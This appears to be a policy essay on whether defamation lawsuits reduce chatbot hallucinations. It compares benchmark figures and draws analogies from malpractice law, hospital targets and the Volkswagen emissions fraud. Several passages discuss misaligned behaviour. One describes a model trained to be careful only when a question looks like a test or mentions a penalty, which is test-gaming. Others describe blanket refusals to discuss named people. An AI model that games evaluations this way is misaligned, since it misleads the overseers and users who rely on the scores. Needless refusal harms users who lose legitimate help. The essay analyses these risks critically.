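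Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which can be used to calculate how many false answers some of these models gave. The table adds Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the net score.

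| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | False answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |

Argon answers only about half the questions, but around 96% of its answers are true, compared with 87% for Fable. Argon is therefore more truthful than Fable, though less knowledgeable.

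The numbers were much worse a year earlier. Jackson and colleagues reported that GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, or about 49 false answers per 100 questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is more accurate than Opus 5.5, so its hallucination rate of 59% means at most about 21 false answers per 100. The newer questions are also harder, because Artificial Analysis removed the ones that most models could answer. OpenAI's models therefore came to produce far fewer falsehoods that nobody could sue over while litigation was growing. This is strong evidence that such falsehoods didn't increase in absolute terms, at least for facts of this kind, but it can't show whether they would have fallen faster without the lawsuits.

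The test probably makes the models that abstain most look better than they would in ordinary use. Few people tell a chatbot to answer only if it is sure, and a model that follows this instruction well may guess more often without it.

### Same law, different error rates

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all face American defamation law, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%, so something other than the law must explain much of the difference. Even for one model, Carbon, the rate is 4% at medium effort, a setting that limits how long it reasons, and 11% at high effort, though Google's lawsuit risk is the same at both settings.

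A defender of lawsuits could answer that companies under the same law can still face different risks. Google is a defendant in more of the defamation cases described earlier than any other developer, and it now has the lowest rates of the three. The change in its rates over time seems to support this argument even more. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the earlier version of the test, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The Decoder also reported that the rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower. Argon then had a rate of 4%. Wolf River and Starbuck both sued Google in 2025, so the improvement followed the lawsuits.

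Google's improvement also followed the publication of AA-Omniscience in November 2025, which gave Google a bad public score on this behaviour, so the dates cannot separate the two explanations. OpenAI's rate rose in the autumn of 2026, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, while state governments were suing the company. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern in either direction, but the benchmark explanation has the advantage that the benchmark measures the behaviour that improved.

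### Famous and little-known people

If lawsuits made developers concentrate on people who can cause them trouble, models should be more accurate about famous people, and they often are. *ADAM* (2025), a test of biographical knowledge, found that GPT-4 answered about 65% of questions correctly for the least-known people and over 90% for the best-known. Qwen2.5-7b, a small open model, scored just over 20% on the least-known and 50–60% on the best-known. Giving the models relevant documents raised most of the commercial systems' scores above 95%, though some of the gap between the least-known and best-known people remained.

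The gap may have narrowed since. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) sorted public figures by how often people viewed their pages and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether it knew them. The model recognised 94.9% of the most-viewed third and 89.4% of the least-viewed third. But even the least-viewed people in that study are public figures, and the job applicant worried about an invented theft is far more obscure. A test built from public records about notable people provides little evidence about someone like that.

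The size of the gap also depends on whether the model has to answer. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they knew about each of 10,000 subjects chosen at random from Wikipedia. They told the models that a list might have 50 to 100 facts for a popular subject and only five or ten for an obscure one. A judging model then checked each fact against the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. These sources supported 76% of GPT-5.4's facts about the least popular subjects, 75% for the middle group and 79% for the most popular. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 51%, 51% and 63%. True facts missing from the sources counted against the model, so these figures probably understate accuracy. GPT-5.4's accuracy barely varied with popularity, which suggests that a model need not be less accurate about obscure subjects if it is allowed to say less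 about them.

None of this shows the effect of legal pressure, because famous people also appear more often in the training text. *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, includes this in its measure of difficulty, because a model is more likely to recall something correctly if the training data mention it often. A model trained without any regard for defamation law would still be more likely to know a film star's birthday than a dentist's.

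Giordano and Razniewski's results support this reading. Their random subjects include many kinds of things that cannot sue, and DeepSeek V3.2 was still more accurate about popular subjects than less popular ones. A sharper test would measure this gap separately for people and for something like rivers. Lawsuits could explain only how much larger the gap was for people.

Fame can also cause errors. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions where the right answer was "none of the above". They chose it 11% of the time and the most famous name on the list 34% of the time. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found the opposite pattern in questions about scientists. Overall, one GPT setting hallucinated in 13.5% of cases where the wrong candidate was less famous and 8.2% where the wrong candidate was more famous.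 The effect of a famous name evidently depends on the kind of question.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also helps to explain the false accusations that reach court. It divided the errors of a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, into those that draw on something the model has learned about the subject and those that do not. The first kind was more common for popular subjects, even though errors overall were rarer. For the least popular subjects, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were errors of the first kind and 94% were errors of the second. For the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Lemley's invented trade-secrets case and Keene's life sentence look like the first kind, since each false claim uses something that really is associated with the person.

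A model can also mistake someone for a celebrity with a similar name. *When the Text Is Silent* slightly altered the names of public figures and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated the altered name as the original person 66% of the time. It treated entirely made-up names as familiar only 5.1% of the time. Better knowledge of famous people does nothing to prevent this kind of mix-up, which resembles the one that led Jeffery Battle to sue Microsoft.

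Developers test their models on facts about people, so they can see whether these errors are falling. OpenAI's test, PersonQA, uses publicly available facts. In its April 2025 safety report on o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, against 16% for the older o1. It explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. The Walters case was still undecided at the time. A company that put lawsuit risk above everything else would probably not have released a model that was twice as likely as its predecessor to say false things about people. These models are old, but they show that false statements about people do not always get the attention that premise 4 implies.

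### Customers and test scores

Customers care about many errors that never lead to lawsuits. A programmer whose code fails because a chatbot invented a command finds out within seconds and may switch to a competing chatbot. Law firms have similar reasons to be strict about errors. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

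This pressure is also uneven, because it is weaker where users don't discover the error. The student who copies 1658 into an essay, for example, may never complain to anybody. AA-Omniscience has a similar bias by design, since Jackson and colleagues chose fields that account for 44% of American wages. Customers and courts miss different errors, but both tend to miss small ones that nobody traces back to the chatbot.

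Customers may also dislike a model that often answers "I don't know". For every hundred questions, Argon's successor, Carbon, gave ten more correct answers and about three more false ones. Many buyers would accept that trade, though a hospital might not.

Test scores add a second pressure, which until recently pushed mostly towards guessing. Kalai and colleagues blamed right-or-wrong scoring and suggested a remedy. A test would state a confidence threshold, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for abstaining. If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, its expected value is

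*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model gains by answering only if it is more than 75% sure.

Jackson and colleagues accepted the diagnosis and set a one-point penalty for wrong answers, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. On their test, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right loses 0.8 points on average.

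The change now affects the rankings that companies advertise. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index, a combined score for comparing models, so that AA-Omniscience accounts for 15% of it, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest, one more right answer adds 0.1 points to its index score. One wrong answer raises its hallucination rate from zero to 1 in 40 and lowers its score by 0.125 points. A first guess therefore raises its expected score only if it has a better than 56% chance of being right. Even under the previous version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed Google's return to the top three partly to "lower hallucinations".

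The rest of the index does not always reward the same behavior. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions where only correct answers count, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A developer could raise its score on both parts by training its model to abstain when the instructions mention a penalty and to guess when they don't. Ordinary users, who mention no penalty, would then get a model that guesses.

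Benchmarks are therefore also imperfect proxies for truthfulness. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have scored zero on their original index, enough to rank fourth out of 36 models. The most cautious real model, however, attempted 42% of the questions. There is also little sign that developers have trained their models on the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), and public scores averaged 0.2 points lower.

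A bigger concern is that the test's questions have short, exact answers, so it cannot detect an explanation of a tax rule that is right in outline but misleads by omission. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that regulators and companies rely too heavily on accuracy and overlook oversimplification, flattery and false impressions of consensus. They note that OpenAI presents accuracy gains as a sign of fewer hallucinations, and quote another company's comparison that treats the two as the same thing. This is a mistake, as the table above shows, because Fable is far more accurate than Argon but gives about six times as many false answers. Li and colleagues also share Volokh's worry that people will check a chatbot less as it seems more reliable.

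Benchmarks cover many more subjects than lawsuits do and give results within days of a model's release. Benchmarks and customers are the most likely reasons that falsehoods nobody can sue over have become less common. A developer with no legal reason to reduce those falsehoods may still have to do so to sell its product.

### How to test the premise

To settle the matter, researchers would need to ask the same model about three groups of facts before and after the complaints: facts about people who complained to the developer, facts about similar people who did not, and facts that aren't about people. They would also need to put the same questions to a competitor's model that nobody had complained about, to measure how much error rates were falling anyway.

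Each kind of response should leave a different pattern, measured against the competitor:

| What the developer did | Errors about complainants | Errors about similar people | Errors about no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed only the reported outputs | Fall | No change | No change |
| Made the model more careful about people | Fall | Fall | No change |
| Made a general fix | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Moved effort away from general accuracy | Fall | Either | Rise |

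Suppose the developer's error rate falls from 20% to 2% for complainants, from 20% to 15% for similar people and from 10% to 7% for facts about no one. If the competitor's rates fall from the same starting points to 15%, 15% and 7%, complaining has helped only the complainants, by 13 percentage points. The last column can rise even if the model did not get worse. If the competitor's error rate for facts about no one had instead fallen from 10% to 4%, the developer's general errors would have improved more slowly than the competitor's. Ordinary error rates cannot show this version of premise 4.

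Two things could spoil the result. People complain when a model is unusually wrong about them, so the error rate for these people would probably fall somewhat at the next update even if the developer did nothing. The similar people therefore need to start with equally high error rates, as well as being equally well known. A complaint may also make the news. Once hundreds of articles explain that Brian Hood reported the bribes, a later model can learn this from its training text without any effort by OpenAI. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying complaints that stayed private, but these are mostly available only to the developers.

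They would also have to count refusals separately from true answers and test the model through the API as well as in the app. Otherwise, a filter that blocks responses containing a person's name would look like a perfect correction.

ADAM and *Beyond Questions* compare subjects of different popularity but do not track complaints. AA-Omniscience follows general facts from one model to the next but has no group of complainants. None of the three can therefore show whether lawsuits have slowed progress elsewhere.

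Outsiders could run a simpler test now by matching living politicians with recently dead ones who have similar coverage and asking models about crimes each might have committed. Falsehoods about the dead carry almost no lawsuit risk. If models made more false accusations against the dead, lawsuit risk would be a plausible explanation and training data an unlikely one. If they made equally many against both groups, either lawsuits have had little effect or developers' precautions have also helped people who cannot sue.

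## Similar effects in medicine, schools and other institutions

AI developers have faced defamation suits for only a few years, so there is little record of how they respond. American doctors have faced malpractice suits for generations, and hospitals, schools and carmakers have long had official targets to meet. Researchers have studied many of these examples, often by comparing places where the pressure changed with places where it did not.

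Medical malpractice is the closest parallel to a developer's lawsuit risk. Patients can sue a doctor whose negligence injured them, and the law aims both to compensate them and to make doctors more careful. The target is safe treatment, and the proxy is a low risk of malpractice claims.

### Negligent injuries and malpractice claims

In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, researchers reviewed the records of patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984. According to *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, medical care injured patients in 3.7% of stays, and negligence caused 27.6% of those injuries. That is about one negligent injury per hundred stays.

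*Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched the records of 31,429 patients with statewide data on malpractice claims. Reviewers judged that 280 of the patients had been injured by negligence, and only eight of those had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, the share who filed was 1.53%, with a confidence interval from zero to 3.2%.

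In the reviewers' judgement, most of the 51 claims in the sample did not concern negligent injuries. Localio and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the total number of claims with the total number of negligent injuries. They estimate that New York had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, which suggests that about 13% of the injured patients sued. The true share is far lower, because most of the claims were about something else.

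Kessler (1999), in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, reported from this research that five-sixths of the cases that led to payment had no evidence of negligence. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, found that the system separated good claims from bad much better than that figure suggests. Doctors read the files of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and judged whether a medical error had injured the patient. They found no error in 37% and no injury in another 3%. Patients received money in 73% of the claims that involved an error and 28% of those that did not, so about a fifth of all paid claims lacked an error or an injury.

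Part of the gap between a fifth and five-sixths may come from definitions, since a doctor can make an error without being negligent. The New York figure is also probably based on a few dozen claims. But the newer study has a weakness too, because its reviewers could see how each claim had ended. Studdert and colleagues told them to ignore the outcomes, which is hard to do.

If the newer figures are roughly right, courts and insurers handle claims tolerably well, and the main weakness of lawsuit risk as a proxy is that so few injured patients make a claim, which better judges would not change. The problem is probably worse for chatbots, because a job applicant may never see what a chatbot told an employer, while a patient who leaves hospital with a new injury at least has a reason to ask questions. Claims are also slow. The average malpractice claim ended five years after the injury.

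### Defensive medicine

Doctors can lower their risk of being sued by being more careful or by practising defensive medicine, which means choosing treatment mainly to avoid lawsuits. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, distinguish two kinds. In "positive" defensive medicine, a doctor orders unnecessary tests so that nobody can complain that one was missed. In "negative" defensive medicine, a doctor avoids risky procedures, even for patients who might benefit. A chatbot that attaches a warning to every answer somewhat resembles the positive kind, and one that refuses to discuss a named person closely resembles the negative kind.

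In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Some states limited doctors' liability in this period, for instance by capping damages. Spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% in those states relative to the others, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. If fear of lawsuits had been keeping patients safe, patients in the reforming states should have done worse after the change. Kessler later put the cost of the extra treatment at more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

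He blames insurance. A malpractice insurer pays the claim and charges careless doctors little more than careful ones, while the patient's health insurer pays for the extra tests. The doctor therefore pays little of the cost of an injury or an excessive precaution.

A cap only limits what a patient can win, but some patients in the US military health system cannot sue at all, which allows a sharper comparison. Active-duty soldiers cannot sue over care from military doctors on a base, but family members treated there can, and so can soldiers treated at civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared these groups in *Defensive Medicine*. They also used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved many soldiers to civilian care, where they could sue.

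*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (NBER, 2018) describes a study by Frakes and Gruber of military health care, covering nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing, with no sign of worse outcomes. Frakes and Gruber call this evidence "suggestive". Soldiers are healthier than most patients. Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried, so they may respond differently to lawsuit risk than doctors who earn more by providing more care.

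Some research contradicts the idea that fear of lawsuits leads doctors to provide more care. The Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine, Revisited* describes a study of nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005. Medicare's spending on hospital care did not change significantly in those states, and its spending on doctors' services rose by 4% to 5%, perhaps because doctors took on more high-risk cases once they had less to fear. The researchers reproduced a fall in spending after the caps of the 1980s, but it shrank to near zero when they controlled for more differences between states. Courtemanche and Garuccio, who reviewed more than 100 findings with funding from the Kentucky Hospital Association, still conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce the overall amount of care without harming patients. However, they find no clear effect on diagnostic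 tests, which are what most people think of as defensive medicine.

The military study remains the best evidence that liability changes what doctors do, since it compares some liability with none. The effect was modest, at 5% of inpatient care, but it supports the strong form of premise 1, at least for doctors, who seem to have changed their everyday practice and not just their response to particular complaints.

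### Whether liability made care safer

Extra tests might be worth paying for if liability also prevented injuries. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of liability risk and the quality of care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found any evidence of one. Of 16 studies of births, seven found limited evidence of an association.

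*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), the journal's editorial on the review, objects that the review grouped subtle changes in the law with quite different measures of risk, such as insurance premiums, and so may have missed real effects. It adds that doctors often know the law only vaguely and do not respond to actual differences in their exposure. A technology company with a legal department is unlikely to have that problem.

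Deaths may also be a poor measure of whether malpractice suits protect patients. In a 2015 review for Jotwell, an online law journal, Nora Freeman Engstrom describes an early version of a study by Zabinski and Black. They compared five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not. Avoidable injuries in hospitals rose by 10% to 15% in the states with new caps. A study of deaths in the first year or two would have missed this, because the rise was gradual and most of the mistakes were not serious enough to kill anyone. The published version, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, also found more non-fatal safety incidents after caps. This is the best evidence that malpractice suits protect patients, though it relies on billing records, and other changes in the same five states may have contributed to the rise.

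*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no decline in quality after caps on damages, but it did find signs that quality improved when states redefined negligence to demand higher clinical standards. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that the improvement came in areas where care had been poor, with no detectable change where it was already good. The level of care the law requires may therefore matter more than how much a doctor stands to lose. If developers respond as doctors did, an industry standard like the one in *Walters* would improve the worst developers without changing the best.

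Limiting joint and several liability also seems to have helped. Under this rule, a patient can collect the whole award from any one of several defendants. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which births went better after states limited the rule, three that showed no effect, and none in which births went worse. This may be because careless doctors had more to lose once they could no longer leave a hospital to pay their share.

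Results are similarly mixed outside malpractice. *Does Tort Deter?*, by van Rooij and Brownlee, covers many kinds of harmful behaviour and finds the evidence that liability prevents harm inconclusive.

### Surgeons' report cards

Few injuries lead to legal claims, but a published score can cover every case of a certain kind. The score should therefore be a better proxy than lawsuits, unless the people being scored can choose which cases to take.

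In December 1990, New York began to publish each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states aimed to improve heart care, and both adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But surgeons know things about their patients that no database records, so they could improve their rates by turning away people who were at higher risk than the data showed.

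In an invented example, a hospital has 900 fairly healthy patients, of whom 1% will die after surgery. It also has 100 very ill patients, of whom 10% will die with surgery and 20% without it. If the hospital operates on everyone, 19 patients die and its surgical death rate is 1.9%. If it turns away the very ill, its surgical death rate falls to 1%, but 29 patients die in total.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this effect by following elderly Medicare patients across the country who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons could not choose who entered this group. The study compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states.

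Bypass surgery rates in the two states rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, on a base of 13.1%, and healthier patients accounted for the entire increase. Among sicker patients, defined as those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points, on a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, on a base of 5.5%. In a separate survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

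One clear benefit of the report cards was that teaching hospitals began to treat sicker heart-attack patients, which suggests that the patients with the most to gain from a good hospital were finding one. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Earlier studies credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements in care, but those studies included only patients who had surgery. When Dranove and colleagues restricted their data the same way, they also found fewer deaths. Researchers would make the same mistake if they ignored a chatbot's refusals.

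### Waiting times in English hospitals

People can game a measure and still improve the thing it measures, as happened in English hospitals. In the early 2000s, the government began publishing star ratings for public health care organisations in England, based heavily on a few key targets. Managers of badly rated hospitals faced public embarrassment and sometimes dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this regime "targets and terror". The rest of the United Kingdom had no such ratings, so it serves as a comparison.

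By March 2003, almost nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, 10% of patients on the waiting list had been waiting that long, as had 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The share of patients in England who spent over four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

Some of the reported improvement was false. Investigators found signs in a third of ambulance services that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident they could treat them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight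 over two years as a result.

Patient surveys help separate real gains from false ones. In 2002–03, most hospitals reported treating at least 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients said this had happened to them. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the patients' figure was 77%. The hospitals' figures were too high in both years, but patients also reported shorter waits.

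Bevan and Hood say that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, or to what extent worse care elsewhere offset it. Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes in a note on Bevan's research, has no doubt that the targets worked and that waits fell "sharply and steadily". The two views are compatible, since waits can fall while other care gets worse. It helped that a shorter wait is itself part of good care, in a way that a lower risk of being sued is not part of truthfulness.

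### School tests, bank accounts and diesel engines

American education policy came to judge schools and teachers largely by their pupils' test scores, although the goal was learning. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) mentions scandals in at least six states where teachers and principals altered scores. Honest teachers can suffer as a result, because if a class arrives with inflated scores, the next year's results will make its new teacher look incompetent.

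The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for cheating in Chicago by searching for suspicious patterns of answers and sudden jumps in scores that did not last. They estimated that staff cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Yet test-based accountability probably also produced some real learning. Thomas Dee and Jacob studied No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law that required states to hold schools accountable for test results. They compared states that already had such a system with states that did not, using a separate national test on which schools had nothing at stake and so no reason to cheat. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, but there was no sign of a gain in reading.

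At the bank Wells Fargo, managers treated the number of products each customer bought as a sign of a lasting relationship, and put employees under intense pressure to sell more. Thomas and Uminsky recount that staff opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. No regulator had imposed this measure, and an AI company could create a similar problem for itself by counting closed complaints.

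Regulators who wanted cleaner air tested car exhaust in laboratories, and Volkswagen deliberately gamed the tests. It put software in about 11 million diesel cars that detected test conditions and switched the emissions controls fully on. In ordinary driving the controls did much less, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover the fraud by measuring exhaust on the road.

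The equivalent of this kind of fraud would be a chatbot that was careful about facts only when a question looked like part of a test. None of the developers' responses described earlier worked this way. OpenAI's name filter, for instance, operated in ordinary use and showed users an error message.

### The multitask model

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In the model, rewarding an easily measured task makes workers put more effort into it. The effect on their other tasks depends on whether that extra effort makes those tasks harder or easier.

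A small version shows how this works. Let *a* be effort on the measured task and *b* effort on the unmeasured one, and suppose that this effort costs the worker

½*a*² + ½*b*² + *kab*

If *k* is positive, the tasks compete, perhaps because both take up the same hours. If *k* is negative, work on one makes the other easier. At first, each unit of effort on either task is worth 6 to the worker, in pay or satisfaction. The employer then raises the reward for the measured task to 9. The worker adds effort to each task until the burden of one more unit equals its reward, so *a* + *kb* = 9 and *b* + *ka* = 6.

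| How the tasks interact | Measured effort, before and after | Unmeasured effort, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (*k* = 0.5) | 4 → 8 | 4 → 2 |
| They don't affect each other (*k* = 0) | 6 → 9 | 6 → 6 |
| They help each other (*k* = −0.5) | 12 → 16 | 12 → 14 |

In the first row, the reward doubles effort on the measured task and halves effort on the other. The employer gains four units of measured work and loses two units of unmeasured work, so the reward does harm if a unit of unmeasured work is worth more than twice as much as a unit of measured work. In the last row, the same reward improves both kinds of work.

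Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay no bonus for the measurable task, however easy it is to measure. Another solution is to give the two tasks to different people. Bevan and Hood summarise the model as showing that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent significant distortion.

The eye clinic fits the first row, because new patients and follow-up patients need the same doctors' time. An AI developer could fit any of the three rows. Long training on facts about people who have complained would fit the first, because it would compete with work on general accuracy. A name filter would not affect that work, so it would fit the second, and a general fix would fit the last.

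### How far AI developers resemble doctors

Chatbots can refuse risky questions in much the same way that surgeons turn away risky patients. Refusing a question is easier than refusing a patient, and there may be no record of what the user would have learned. Users with the hardest questions will lose the most, as high-risk heart patients did.

Malpractice law also covers a much larger share of doctors' mistakes than defamation law covers of chatbots' mistakes. Any patient might be injured and sue, so a doctor has a legal reason to take care with all of them. If liability still has only a weak and disputed effect on patient safety, there is little reason to expect defamation suits to do more for chatbots' truthfulness.

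The effect might be stronger for developers, though. As Engstrom notes in Jotwell, doctors have moral and professional reasons to avoid harming patients whatever the law says, so there may have been little carelessness left for lawsuits to correct. Insurance also shields doctors from most of the cost of a claim, while a large developer is more likely to pay its own legal bills. The developer may also lose customers if its chatbot is so cautious that it keeps refusing to answer.

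The biggest difference is scale. An extra precaution takes a doctor time and money with every patient, while a developer can change its model once and affect every user. If a change prevents one false statement in every ten million answers, a chatbot that gives a billion answers a day would make 100 fewer false statements daily, including some that nobody could sue over. A general fix can therefore be worth its cost to a developer even if the same improvement would be too expensive for a hospital to make patient by patient.

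Scale also makes the poor responses easier. When a surgeon turns away a risky patient, other surgeons can still operate, but when a developer makes its model refuse a subject, all the model's users lose its help with that subject at once. Volkswagen used one piece of software to evade emissions tests in millions of cars.

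## When lawsuits make models more accurate in general

Scale is also the best argument for lawsuits. A popular chatbot answers questions about far more people than its developer could list, and the developer can't predict which of them it will defame. A name filter can't prevent the first false accusation against someone, because names are added only after a complaint, and the Munich ruling makes the developer responsible even for that first accusation. The only way to prevent it is to build a model that makes up less about everyone. Invented crimes and wrong birthdays can have the same cause, so that model might also get more birthdays right, or at least answer "I don't know" more often.

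Lawsuits can make models more accurate in general even if developers don't care about truth, as long as doing so costs developers less than the alternatives. Whether it does depends on how many people complain and how much each complaint costs.

### A break-even example

Suppose a general fix costs $10 million a year and prevents 80% of complaints. If an average complaint costs the developer *c* dollars, the fix pays for itself when

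complaints per year > $10 million ÷ (0.8 × *c*)

The fix is justified only if the developer faces more than 625 complaints a year at $20,000 each, or more than about 63 at $200,000 each.

The cost of a complaint depends on the developer's other options for resolving it. Suppose a $500 patch to the reported output resolves nine complaints in ten, and the tenth costs another $20,000. The average cost then falls to $2,500 per complaint, and the break-even point rises to 5,000 complaints. The table shows how these figures change if patches work less often or claims become more expensive.

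| Developer's alternative to the general fix | Cost of a complaint that no patch ends | Average cost per complaint | Break-even number of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | $20,000 | $20,000 | 625 |
| Patch that works 90% of the time | $20,000 | $2,500 | 5,000 |
| Patch that works 50% of the time | $20,000 | $10,500 | about 1,190 |
| Patch that works 90% of the time | $200,000 | $20,500 | about 610 |
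| No patch | $200,000 | $200,000 | about 63 |

Reliable patches can offset a tenfold increase in the cost of claims, so a developer that has them and faces $200,000 claims needs about as many complaints to justify the general fix as one that lacks them and faces $20,000 claims. Courts can therefore strongly influence which remedy developers choose by deciding what counts as an adequate response. If James Keene can show that Google's corrections kept failing, developers will have less reason to rely on patches. Under Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal, a working patch would be an adequate response.

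The number of complaints matters just as much, and so far few have reached court. Even if one developer had faced all nine American suits filed by June 2026 in a single year, each suit would have had to cost it about $1.4 million to justify the fix. That is possible, since Starbuck alone is seeking more than $15 million from Google, but a developer that expects to win most of its cases will not budget for that much.

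Complaints to companies and regulators are easier to make than lawsuits, and AI is making them easier still. *KI-genererte klager presser Datatilsynet* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that AI wrote all or part of nearly half the complaints that Norway's data-protection authority received in December 2025. These complaints, which were not only about chatbots, left the authority less time for its other work, so a large increase could slow the enforcement that complaints depend on. Fines could make complaints much more costly to companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that the EU's data-protection law allows penalties of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which would be $400 million for a company with $10 billion in sales.

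Legal savings only have to cover the part of a fix's cost that added revenue doesn't. If a $10 million fix brings in $8 million from customers, legal savings have to cover the other $2 million, which at $20,000 per complaint takes 125 complaints instead of 625. This is probably the most realistic way for lawsuits to improve accuracy in general, because developers already have commercial reasons to reduce errors and might need only a small push. But if the fix makes the model say "I don't know" so often that customers leave, legal savings have to cover the lost revenue too.

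### A fix that covers only people

Lawsuits can lead a developer to make its model more accurate about people and companies but not about subjects like history and medicine. Suppose each complaint costs the developer $20,000. Training the model to be more careful only when it discusses people or companies costs $4 million and prevents 75% of complaints, so it pays for itself above 267 complaints a year. Extending the training to all subjects costs another $6 million and prevents only another 5% of complaints, mostly about things like bad medical advice, so the extra spending pays for itself only above 6,000 complaints a year. A developer that receives 1,000 complaints a year and considers only lawsuits will therefore choose the narrower training.

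Some of the benefit might still extend to other topics, since a model trained to hold back when it has little information about a person may also hold back about an obscure treaty. But a fix limited to claims about people might not teach this general caution. Henderson and colleagues warn that liability may encourage systems that produce only positive statements about people, or none at all. Such a system would be less useful to a student learning about painful historical events, and it might withhold true reports about a sexual predator from someone who needed them.

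### Looking things up

Search grounding, which researchers call retrieval-augmented generation, is the best candidate for a general fix. Before the model answers, software searches the web or a database for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Without them, a model may date the Peace of Westphalia to 1658, but with an encyclopedia entry in its input, it only has to copy the correct year, 1648. This helps with any subject that has reliable sources, whether or not anyone could sue over a mistake.

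Popchanovska and colleagues conclude from earlier research that grounding reduces hallucination, but that its effect depends heavily on how good, complete and current the documents are. It also makes a system slower and more complicated. In one legal study they cite, general-purpose models hallucinated in 58% to 88% of their answers to checkable questions about US federal court cases. In another, two big legal publishers' research tools both made things up in over 17% of their answers, even though they search legal databases. The two studies used different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of search alone, and today's models are much better.

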